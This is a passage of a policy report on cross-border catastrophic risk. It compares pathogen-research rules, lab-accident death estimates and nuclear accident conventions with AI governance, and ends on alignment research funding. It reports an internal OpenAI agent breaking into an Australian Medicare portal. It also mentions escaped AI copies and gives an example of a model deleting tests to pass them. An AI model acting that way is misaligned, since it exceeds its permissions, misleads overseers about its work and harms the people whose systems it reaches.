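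None of these rules specifies how officials should weigh a foreign death against an American one. The 2026 policy defines serious harm as damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, with no territorial limit. But its purpose clause refers to the nation's security and danger to Americans, and the director of the National Institutes of Health justifies the ban by the danger to "American lives" in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

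An outright ban protects foreigners as well as Americans, whatever its motive. This counts against the idea that a government that looks after only its own people will always allow too much risk. Whose deaths the board counts matters more for borderline proposals, where it has to compare risks with benefits.

A ban can also deprive foreigners of useful research. About half of the 40 projects that the US government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, but it kills more than a million people a year, nearly all of them outside the United States. A government that counted only Americans would have had little reason to hurry the review of these projects, though there is no evidence that officials chose them because the patients were foreign. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk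 Life Sciences Research* (2026), potentially dangerous projects stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements. The new policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions.

The size of the benefits is disputed. The US Government Accountability Office's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, but that there was no broad agreement on the extent to which it had led directly to vaccines. The American microbiologists' society objected that the ban would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

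The new policy also changes how officials identify dangerous work. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a move from a limited list of pathogens to a test based on possible consequences. California's computing threshold for AI models is more like the list. It is easy to apply but can miss a dangerous model that took less computing power to train. A test based on consequences can cover such a model, but developers may not know in advance whether they have to comply. According to the Chinese report, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter rules, said the new policy could prove either too lax or too strict.

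### Gryphon's assessment counted the whole world

NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a small consultancy, $1.1 million for the study, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented the results to the board. Gryphon calculated the risk from accidents by multiplying three quantities:

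1. the probability that someone outside containment becomes infected
2. the probability that the outbreak escapes local control
3. the consequences of a global outbreak.

For the last step, Gryphon Scientific modelled how a disease would spread in 12 groups of countries, based on their differences in age, household size and schooling. Its *Global Demographics Supporting SEIR Modeling* lists 354 million people in North America, out of a total of about 7.2 billion. About 95% of the people at risk in the model therefore lived elsewhere, and their deaths were counted in the same way as American deaths.

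Counting harm worldwide changes which experiments look most dangerous. Gryphon found that making an influenza virus resistant to antiviral drugs would worsen an outbreak only in rich countries, because only they hold large stocks of the drugs. An analysis limited to Americans would therefore rank drug resistance higher, relative to other dangers, than a global analysis would.

Gryphon Scientific's assessment shows that a national government can count deaths worldwide at trivial cost. But it compared altered viruses with natural ones and did not say how much risk was acceptable, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) could only advise. No later rule used the foreign deaths in the analysis to limit what American agencies could fund.

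### How many deaths per laboratory each year?

In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, published an estimate of the danger. From past accidents in high-containment laboratories, they estimated about a 0.2% chance per laboratory each year that a worker would become infected. They put the chance that such an infection would start a pandemic at 5–60%. Together these give a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Assuming a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion, they estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The 2,000 figure combines the high probability with the low death toll, and using the low end of both gives 200.

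Fouchier started from the same data but reached a very different estimate. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis written for the same government review, reports his conclusion that a laboratory taking the special precautions used in the H5N1 work would cause a pandemic about once every 33 billion years.

Gryphon was cautious about absolute numbers. It knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, but thought some might have gone unreported, and it illustrated the risk by assuming three. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, used Gryphon's figures to calculate the expected deaths from work on a contagious form of bird flu:

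1. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.15% a year.
2. Stricter safety measures, like those in SARS laboratories, cut this to 3% of that level, or 0.0045%.
3. About 0.4% of infections lead to a pandemic, so the chance of one is about 1 in 5.6 million a year.
4. If the virus infects a quarter of the world and kills 5% of those infected, about 90 million people die.

The result is 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz thinks even this is too low. Gryphon assumed that an infected worker must first cause a local outbreak, which then becomes a pandemic, whereas Klotz argues that one worker could start a pandemic directly. Removing that step raises the estimate 50-fold, to 820 deaths.

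The accident record cannot establish how likely a laboratory infection with a contagious influenza virus is to spread. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories sent the authorities 639 reports of possible releases, including 11 infections, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. None of the 11 people died or infected anyone else. But even if each infection had a 20% chance of spreading, there would be about a 9% chance that none of the 11 would spread. Many of the microbes on the American watch list also rarely pass between people, so these cases are weak evidence about a contagious influenza virus.

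With an American value of statistical life of $14.2 million for everyone, and assuming that Americans suffer 4.2% of the deaths, the estimates imply these yearly costs for one laboratory:

| Estimate | Expected deaths worldwide | Cost if only Americans count | Cost if everyone counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, upper end | 1.4 million | $835 billion | $20 trillion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, lower end | 2,000 | $1.2 billion | $28 billion |
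| Klotz, using Gryphon's figures | 16.4 | $10 million | $233 million |
| Fouchier, if the pandemic kills 1.4 billion | 0.04 | $25,000 | $600,000 |

Suppose the laboratory's work is worth $50 million a year, all of it to Americans. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, a government should stop the work even if it counts only Americans, and the same holds if the expected toll is 200 deaths. On Fouchier's figures, it should allow the work even if it counts everyone. Counting foreigners changes the decision only on Klotz's central estimate. On Klotz's higher figure of 820 deaths, the cost to Americans alone would be $490 million, so the laboratory should close whether or not foreigners are counted.

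Counting foreign deaths as well as domestic ones makes a 24-fold difference here, while the experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of millions. Disagreement over the probability therefore explains much more of the dispute about pathogen research than neglect of foreign deaths does. The same may be true of AI, since estimates of its risk also vary enormously.

### What funding rules reach, and what they miss

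Every American rule since 2014 has worked mainly by attaching conditions to federal money, which leaves privately funded work largely unregulated, apart from general laws on access to certain pathogens. The 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping dangerous research by all American organisations would require a new statute. Under the policy, a group of agencies will explore further measures for privately funded work.

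The policy extends a little beyond federal grants. A university that receives federal money for life sciences must report dangerous projects each year, even if someone else funds them. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures, although not adopting them could affect its chances of getting federal money later. Work done entirely on computers is mostly exempt, even if it designs new biological agents. The policy calls for an interagency group to monitor research that combines biology with AI.

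A 2022 dispute between Boston University and the NIH showed how easily confusion can arise over whether research needs federal review. Local authorities had approved the university's work on a modified coronavirus, but when its scientists reported the work, NIH officials said the university should have consulted them. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and did not need NIH's clearance.

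Funding conditions can also control suppliers. According to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, NIH announced in November 2026 that, starting in July 2027, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic genetic material only from firms that follow the government's screening policy. A firm that wants those customers will have to follow the policy even if it receives no grant. A government could use its AI contracts in the same way.

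Grants also let a funder regulate laboratories abroad. American money supported Fouchier's work in Rotterdam, so an American board could influence research that a Dutch university had approved. The 2026 policy requires foreign institutions to meet American safety standards if they want American funding, and bars funding for work in "countries of concern". The safety standards protect people near the foreign laboratory, though those people have no say in American policy. But if the United States cuts off a laboratory, it can no longer use funding to make that laboratory safer. The laboratory may find another funder with weaker conditions, and the danger to Americans would remain.

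### Licensing in Europe, Canada and China

Other governments regulate the laboratory or the experiment, whoever pays for it. Under a 2009 European Union directive on genetically modified microbes, work in the two highest of four risk classes needs prior consent from a national authority. The applicant must assess the risks to human health and the environment, and the directive doesn't limit the assessment to the laboratory's own country. After an accident, a government must immediately alert any other member state that could be affected. The Netherlands would therefore have to warn Belgium if an accident at a Rotterdam laboratory put Belgians in danger, but the directive wouldn't require it to warn Kenya.

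Canada requires a licence for most work with human pathogens, including work in private companies. The Public Health Agency of Canada can suspend or revoke a licence. The law's purpose is to protect the health and safety of the public, but it does not specify whether that includes people outside Canada.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, also covers private work. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out biotechnology research that the state classes as high or medium risk, and they must get approval for it or register it. The law's stated aims include protecting national security and the lives and health of the people, and promoting a "community with a shared future for mankind". The last phrase is a standard Chinese foreign policy slogan, so it doesn't show that regulators take foreign deaths into account.

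These systems cover more laboratories than the American one, but a broad licence requirement does not guarantee strict decisions. The United States now refuses to fund some experiments that another country's regulator could approve. Foreigners would be safest if a country applied an American-style refusal of the most dangerous work to all its laboratories.

### What the international rules require

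No international body can block an experiment on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Klotz and Sylvester pointed out in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (2014) that there were no international regulations or guidelines for deciding whether such research should go ahead. Later agreements have not filled that gap.

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, apply mainly once an outbreak has begun. A government must assess reports of urgent health events within 48 hours and, if an event could become an international emergency, notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of that assessment. The duty applies whatever the cause, including a laboratory accident, and WHO can then warn other countries. But a laboratory near miss that infects nobody will not usually require notification, so other countries may never learn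 of it. Kenya has no source of warnings comparable to WHO for AI incidents in California.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, does more about prevention. It requires members' pandemic prevention plans to cover the management of biological risks in laboratories, including accidental release and misuse. How much each country must do depends on its capacity, and WHO gets no power to change national laws or policies. Countries could not sign the agreement until they had adopted an annex on sharing pathogens, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States left the negotiations in January 2025 and WHO itself a year later. Unless that changes, the agreement will not bind the United States, one of the largest funders of gain-of-function research.

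The United States has a selfish reason to want stronger international rules. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes Gryphon's work to imply a 0.002–0.1% yearly chance that accidents in American research would start a pandemic. It assumes that the United States does a quarter of the relevant research, which would mean that three-quarters of the accident risk to Americans comes from other countries. Even a strict domestic ban would leave that risk in place.

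### Has restriction moved the work elsewhere?

There is little direct evidence that American restrictions have driven this research abroad. Scientific American noted during the 2014 pause that the United States was a major funder but not the only one, so the research could move elsewhere. In 2013 a Chinese team in Harbin published experiments comparable to the disputed bird flu work, without depending on American grants. Their work shows that the ability to do this research had spread, but not that American rules had caused anyone to move.

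Knowledge can spread even when no restriction pushes research elsewhere. Klotz quotes Gryphon's estimate that about 40 American groups could do some of this work, and that a new discovery in virology may lead to between one and 70 new groups worldwide within 10 to 15 years. Measuring leakage would require separating this ordinary growth from work that moved because of American rules.

A national ban could increase the total risk even if only a modest share of the research moved abroad, because laboratories differ in safety. Carbon leakage is different because a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted. If foreign laboratories were four times as likely as American ones to have a serious accident, an American ban would increase the total risk once more than a quarter of the banned work moved to them. If they were equally safe, the ban would reduce the total risk unless all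 of the work moved.

### Where AI differs

| | Pathogen research | Frontier AI | Which is easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial prize | Small; governments pay for much of the work | Large; customers and investors pay | Pathogen research |
| Number of actors | About 40 capable groups in the United States alone | A few leading developers, mostly in two countries | AI |
| Cost of entry | A specialised laboratory and trained staff | Billions of dollars at the frontier | AI, for now |
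| How quickly harm returns to the home state | Usually at once, near the laboratory | Possibly at once, or only after harm abroad | Pathogen research |

The commercial incentive to build frontier AI is probably the most important difference from pathogen research. When the US government withdraws a grant, it removes the main reason to do many pathogen experiments. It could not stop Anthropic that way, because the company's money comes from customers and investors. Controlling frontier AI therefore requires legal power over private companies. California and New York already have some, so their AI laws have broader coverage than federal pathogen policy. But neither state can block a model because it considers the model too dangerous, whereas the federal government can refuse to pay for an experiment for that reason.

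AI developers are easier to find and inspect than hundreds of laboratories because there are few of them. The high cost of entering the field also makes oversight easier, but as that cost falls, AI will come to resemble pathogen research, in which dozens of modestly funded groups could each cause a disaster.

An accident in a pathogen laboratory would normally infect a worker first, then family, colleagues and neighbours. On Gryphon's figures for seasonal influenza, about one in five local outbreaks becomes a pandemic, so for every pandemic there should be about four smaller outbreaks that stop near the laboratory, among people who can complain to the government responsible. An AI model sold worldwide could do its first serious damage in Nairobi, and an escaped copy might run on computers in many countries at once. The home state's citizens might suffer none of the early accidents, so its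 government would have less warning and less political pressure to act before a larger one.

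## Nuclear accident conventions and the law of cross-border harm

A government that lets a company endanger people abroad may already be breaking international law. The duty to prevent serious cross-border harm is older than nuclear power, which led governments to add treaties on warning other countries and compensating victims. In June 2026 an AI agent built by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and we can use that case to check what such rules would change for AI.

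### From a smelter to a general duty

In the 1930s, fumes from a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington state, and the two governments took the dispute to arbitration. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the tribunal ordered Canada in 1938 to pay $78,000 for the damage since 1932. In 1941 it ruled that no state may let anyone use its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. It held Canada responsible even though a private company ran the smelter, so a home state cannot escape this duty by arguing that an AI developer is a private company. But the tribunal also required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury, which nobody can supply for a catastrophe that has not happened.

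In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, tried to fill this gap with draft articles on prevention. The text, in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), covers activities with a low probability of "disastrous" harm in another country, whether or not the two countries share a border. Before allowing such an activity, a state should:

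1. assess the possible harm abroad
2. send the assessment to every country likely to be affected
3. wait up to six months for replies
4. consult any of those countries that asks, and look for a fair balance of interests
5. take their interests into account even if the talks fail.

The example AI project is worth $10,000 to each American and nothing to anyone else, and it carries a 1 in 5,000 risk of a worldwide catastrophe. Under the articles, the United States would have to send its assessment to nearly 200 governments and put off its decision for up to six months. It could then approve the project anyway, because affected states have no veto, as the International Law Commission (2001) explained in its commentary. But the articles would not allow it to count only American deaths. They do not specify how much weight foreign lives must get, so a government that discounted them by 90% could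 argue that it had complied and still approve this project.

The articles are not binding. The UN General Assembly merely took note of them, according to Pemmaraju's *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023), and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no resulting treaty as of 2015. The articles also cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", which would include harm from an engineered virus but probably not an AI system's theft of medical records. A state may also withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, and a home state could stretch this exception to cover most of what it knows about a frontier model.

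### What due diligence demands

Even without a treaty, states have a duty under customary law to prevent serious harm across borders. Customary law consists of practices that states follow because they regard them as legally required. Most of the cases concern the environment, but the duty also covers other kinds of harm. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania liable in 1949 because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

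The standard is due diligence, meaning the care that a responsible government would take given the danger and its own resources. Whether a state has broken the law therefore depends on the care it took, whether or not an accident happened. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Uruguay and Argentina, the ICJ found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly but had not unlawfully polluted the river. The court also held that a government must both pass rules and enforce them on public and private companies.

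It is unclear whether the United States meets this standard for AI. On 4 December 2026 it had no binding federal safety law for frontier models, and California and New York cannot block a release. This looks careless if the danger is serious, but experts disagree about whether loss of control is plausible, and no court has applied the duty to catastrophic AI risk. Another country would also struggle to get a judgment against the United States or China, since neither accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction.

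### Must states already regulate extinction risk?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that they must. The three legal scholars combine environmental law with human rights law:

1. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.
2. Governments and courts have extended this principle to public health and dangerous technologies, so it is now a general principle of international law.
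3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including uncertain ones and those that private companies create.
4. A state owes this protection to people abroad if the danger comes from its territory.
5. States must therefore regulate the risk of extinction from AI now.

The duty to protect life from foreseeable threats has the best support. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil rights, holds that a state can violate the right to life by neglecting such a threat even if nobody dies. In a 2022 decision on a complaint against Australia, it considered dangers that sea-level rise could pose 10 to 15 years later.

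The claim that precaution is a general principle is weaker. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had settled the question, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argues that in general international law the principle covers only the environment. Even where it applies, it may permit a government to regulate without requiring it to. In several of the cases Druzin and colleagues cite, the principle served to defend a government's restrictions on a product against a legal challenge.

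Druzin and colleagues base the duty to people abroad mainly on a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about environmental damage. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when it rejected a claim by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries over their greenhouse gas emissions. Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law partly because it has courts and committees that can hear complaints. But the United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights and China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so no human rights court can bind either main home state.

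Druzin and colleagues write that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a version of it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. They are answering a common objection to precaution, that AI's benefits are certain while the danger is speculative.

Their argument, if it succeeds, rules out doing nothing but does not determine how much a government should do. They leave the form of regulation open, and the principle requires only cost-effective measures. A government that made developers publish safety plans could claim to have met its duty.

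### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later the fallout set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months after the explosion, and it took effect that October.

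The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state responsible must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must then promptly supply what it knows about the time, place and cause of the accident, the likely spread of the material and the protective measures it has taken. Each member must name a contact point that other countries can reach at any hour.

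The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including the United States, China and Australia. Kenya is not listed but would still benefit, because the parties and the IAEA must warn any country that a nuclear accident may physically affect, even if it has not joined.

The duty has gaps. The country that had the accident decides whether it could matter abroad, the convention sets no penalty for silence, and members can opt out of binding rulings on disputes. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. Other countries still knew that something had gone wrong, because anyone with the right instruments can detect radiation. Evidence that an AI agent has broken into a computer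 system is mostly in the developer's and the victim's records, so other countries have no equivalent of the Swedish alarm.

Chernobyl shows that a technological disaster can cross borders, but its worst effects stayed close to the reactor. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year, all in the Soviet Union. Distance offers much less protection against an AI disaster. The Soviet government had every reason to protect people living near the reactor and still ran an unsafe one, which supports the view that disregard for foreigners is only part of the problem.

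### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Three conventions govern compensation for victims in other countries. They share a bargain in which victims can claim more easily and the industry faces a predictable bill:

- The operator of the reactor pays, even if it was not at fault, and victims cannot sue its suppliers.
- The operator must have insurance or other funds available to pay claims.
- The law may cap the total and sets a deadline for claims.
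- The courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear every claim and may not treat foreign victims worse than local ones.

| Convention | Money available | Some members | Some countries outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (1960), with a supplementary treaty | €1.5 billion | France, Germany, United Kingdom | United States, China, Russia |
| Vienna (1963) | At least $5 million at 1963 gold values, or roughly $400 million for countries that accepted a 1997 revision | Russia, Ukraine, Argentina | United States, China, France |
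| Supplementary compensation (1997, in force since 2015) | Roughly $400 million from the country of the accident, plus a shared international fund | United States, Japan, India, Canada | China, Russia, France |

According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, at least €700 million in compensation under the Paris system comes from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the operator's government and €300 million from the member states together. Victims generally have ten years to claim for property and, under a 2004 revision, 30 years for injuries, because radiation can take decades to cause cancer. The supplementary compensation convention reserves half of its shared fund for victims outside the country where the accident happened, which is unusual for a treaty.

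Who benefits from the conventions depends on which countries have joined. China has the world's second-largest fleet of reactors and belongs to none of the three. Until a protocol linking the Paris and Vienna conventions took effect in 1992, victims in a country that belonged to one had no claim under the other.

The Soviet Union belonged to neither system in 1986 and paid foreign victims nothing. Other governments compensated their own farmers. Britain, for example, paid £1.30 for each sheep that inspectors had to check for radiation, and it lifted the last restrictions only in 2012. Several governments considered claiming against the Soviet Union, but none made a formal claim.

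Yet the Soviet Union had recently paid for a smaller nuclear accident. In 1978 one of its reactor-powered satellites broke up over northern Canada. A 1972 treaty makes a state liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not at fault. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, partly under that treaty, and received 3 million. The two cases differ in many ways, but they suggest that a clear rule agreed in advance helps victims get paid.

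The sums are also small compared with the possible damage. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has passed ¥10 trillion, or more than $60 billion. The Paris system's full €1.5 billion would cover less than 3% of that.

### Three months to warn Australia

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents the government gave to parliament.

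OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public address for reporting security flaws. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

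Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long" and called the manner of notification unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government set up a taskforce, which will also consider whether a crime occurred.

The warning took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Rules like those of the nuclear convention would have shortened some of the delay:

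| Stage | Delay | Relevant nuclear rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | None | None |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 days | Immediate notice to affected countries | Cut to a few days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | Contact point open at all hours | Cut to hours |

The total might have fallen to about two months. The longest delay would have remained, because nobody can report a breach they have not noticed. Better monitoring of the agent would have helped Australia more than a notification treaty.

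Even the shorter delays would have shrunk only if the rules had applied to the breach. The nuclear convention binds only governments, so the US government could have passed on only what OpenAI told it. A domestic law would have to require developers to report such incidents quickly. The breach might also have been too minor, because an AI convention that copied the nuclear threshold for notification would require a warning only if an accident could affect safety in another country. An agent reading non-public files without reaching patient records may not meet that test.

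Nuclear liability rules would have let Services Australia recover its losses without proving that OpenAI was negligent. They would not have settled where to sue, because a reactor has one location, while an AI agent can run on a server in one country and cause damage on a server in another. Governments would have to choose between courts in the developer's country, where it has most of its assets, and courts in the victim's country, which are easier for the victim to use.

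### When a warning could help attackers

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. Unlike in the Medicare case, both companies had told the US government before anyone else. They did not name the affected methods and said the public faced no immediate threat.

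Some countries learned of the discovery before others. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the United States briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Other countries, such as Kenya, may have had no warning until the companies' announcement.

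Some of this secrecy is justified. A forecast of where fallout will land helps people take shelter and is of little use to an attacker, but if the details of a broken encryption method were sent to 190 governments, they would probably reach someone who wanted to use them. The companies told everyone to adopt the newer standards but did not explain how the attack works.

But this gives the home state an advantage that nuclear accidents do not create. A government that learns of a weakness first can protect its own networks, and it could also use the weakness to spy on countries that don't yet know about it. There is no public evidence that the US government spied in this way. A notification treaty for AI could reduce the temptation by setting a deadline for the home state to tell every government which systems need replacing, even if the method stays secret.

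### Which AI incidents should cross a border?

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Three kinds of incident would trigger one immediately, even if nobody has been hurt: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone steals a model's weights; or a developer loses control of its system. The idea for these immediate triggers comes from the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of even a single case of smallpox. For other incidents, the criteria cover how severe the harm is, whether it could spread across borders, whether it is irreversible and whether a near miss revealed a danger elsewhere. Small incidents with the same cause count together.

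Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five warranted international coordination, two a lower-level alert, and three no response. One of the three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which suggests that the criteria can still fail to flag a serious near miss. They also found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are mostly triggered only after someone has been harmed, when a warning may be too late for the countries that would be harmed next.

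The Medicare breach would probably have triggered at least an alert. In the test, an exposed database on a platform for AI agents triggered one because of the damage it might have caused, although it did little actual harm. If officials judged that OpenAI had lost control of its agent, the breach would have called for full international coordination. But Gomez and colleagues stress that criteria are useless without data, and nobody recorded the breach for up to 54 days.

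The nuclear model also fits some AI harms badly because it is built around a single accident with a beginning and an end. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is around 500,000 people in many countries, and there is no particular day on which one government should notify the others. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers monitor such rates and report abnormal rises, much as banks do with fraud losses.

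The United States and China have started with a narrower arrangement. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could be very valuable in a crisis. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Washington could quickly explain that it was an accident, not an attack. But a channel between two governments would not have helped Australia in June. A Chinese or American model could harm any of the roughly 190 other countries, which also need a way to receive warnings.

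### Damage that no fund can cover

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics considers whether liability for AI could copy the nuclear system, in which insurers pay first, then national funds, and finally an international pool. Another model is the compensation scheme for Covid-19 vaccines in poorer countries, which paid injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A similar scheme for AI would help victims in countries with weak courts, such as the families in the earlier example of 60 deaths in a Kenyan hospital.

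Tran does not propose a specific institution and sees serious obstacles. Public money in the pool could leave taxpayers with the losses while developers keep the profits. It is also unclear which company should pay. A reactor's operator is usually large, but the firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American model may be a start-up in a poor country. For the most dangerous capabilities, making the developer of the underlying model pay seems more sensible, since it can test the model better and afford more insurance.

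A cap on liability would weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $100 million. If liability stops at $1.7 billion, roughly the Paris total, the developer expects to pay only $1.7 million. The developer would therefore refuse to spend $20 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent expected damage worth five times its cost.

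Removing the cap would solve this problem only up to the value of the company. A disaster that killed a million people would be a loss of $14.2 trillion at the American value of a statistical life. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay about 7% of that, so even unlimited liability would leave the other 93% uncounted.

No one could bring a claim after human extinction, and compulsory insurance wouldn't help, because insurers have no reason to charge for a disaster after which they would never have to pay. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a disaster too large to compensate. Developers would then pay for that risk while they still can, but only if a smaller accident happens first.

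For the largest risks, the useful rules are therefore those that apply before an accident, and the nuclear treaties' rules of this kind are weak. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires members to license reactors, keep regulators separate from the agencies that promote nuclear power, and submit regular reports for other members to review. It has no penalties, and each country still decides how much risk to accept from its own reactors. Countries near a planned reactor have a right to be consulted if it could affect them. An equivalent rule for frontier AI would have to give every country that right.

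## Public funding of alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A model told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests, for example. Researchers look for ways to train models not to do such things, and to detect when a model is hiding what it has done. Once they publish a method, developers in Hangzhou and San Francisco can both use it, and people in Kenya are safer if they do. Published results are therefore a global public good, and each government has some reason to let another pay for them.

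### One programme and five countries

Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and is worth $60 million to each of five countries. If they split the cost equally, each pays $20 million and comes out $40 million ahead. A country that paid the full $100 million would lose $40 million, so none will fund the programme alone.

If the $100 million programme were worth $120 million to one of the five countries because it has more people to protect, that country would pay the whole cost and still gain $20 million. The other four would benefit for free. But the country would fund too little research, because it would turn down a second $100 million programme worth $60 million to it and $180 million to all five.

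The stakes in AI are high enough that several countries could each benefit from funding alignment research alone. On Shulman and Thornley's conservative figures, a $100 million programme repays the United States if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 6.5 million. Britain's economy is about an eighth as large, so if lives are valued by income, the programme repays Britain if it lowers the probability by roughly 1 in 800,000. Nobody can measure changes that small, but a government that took the danger seriously could still justify such a programme without any partners.

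### What governments spend

Government AI safety budgets usually combine alignment research with testing and standards work. Testing measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and standards specify how companies should test. Both are useful, but researchers can catch a model deceiving people without learning how to build one that won't.

Britain has the largest clearly identified budget. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) plans to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year until 2029/30 to "maintain current operations". HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards.

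AISI's main contribution to alignment is a grant fund, the Alignment Project. It began in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, as the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports. Canadian and Australian public bodies, Microsoft, Anthropic and several charities also contributed.

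The British government promised a second round of funding for the summer of 2026. But *The Alignment Project*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), now lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A separate British agency, ARIA, has a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to find mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely.

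The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is much smaller. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put its 2026 budget at $11 million and the administration's request for 2027 at $28 million. The requested money would pay mainly for testing, including tests for cyber and biological threats and studies of Chinese models. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

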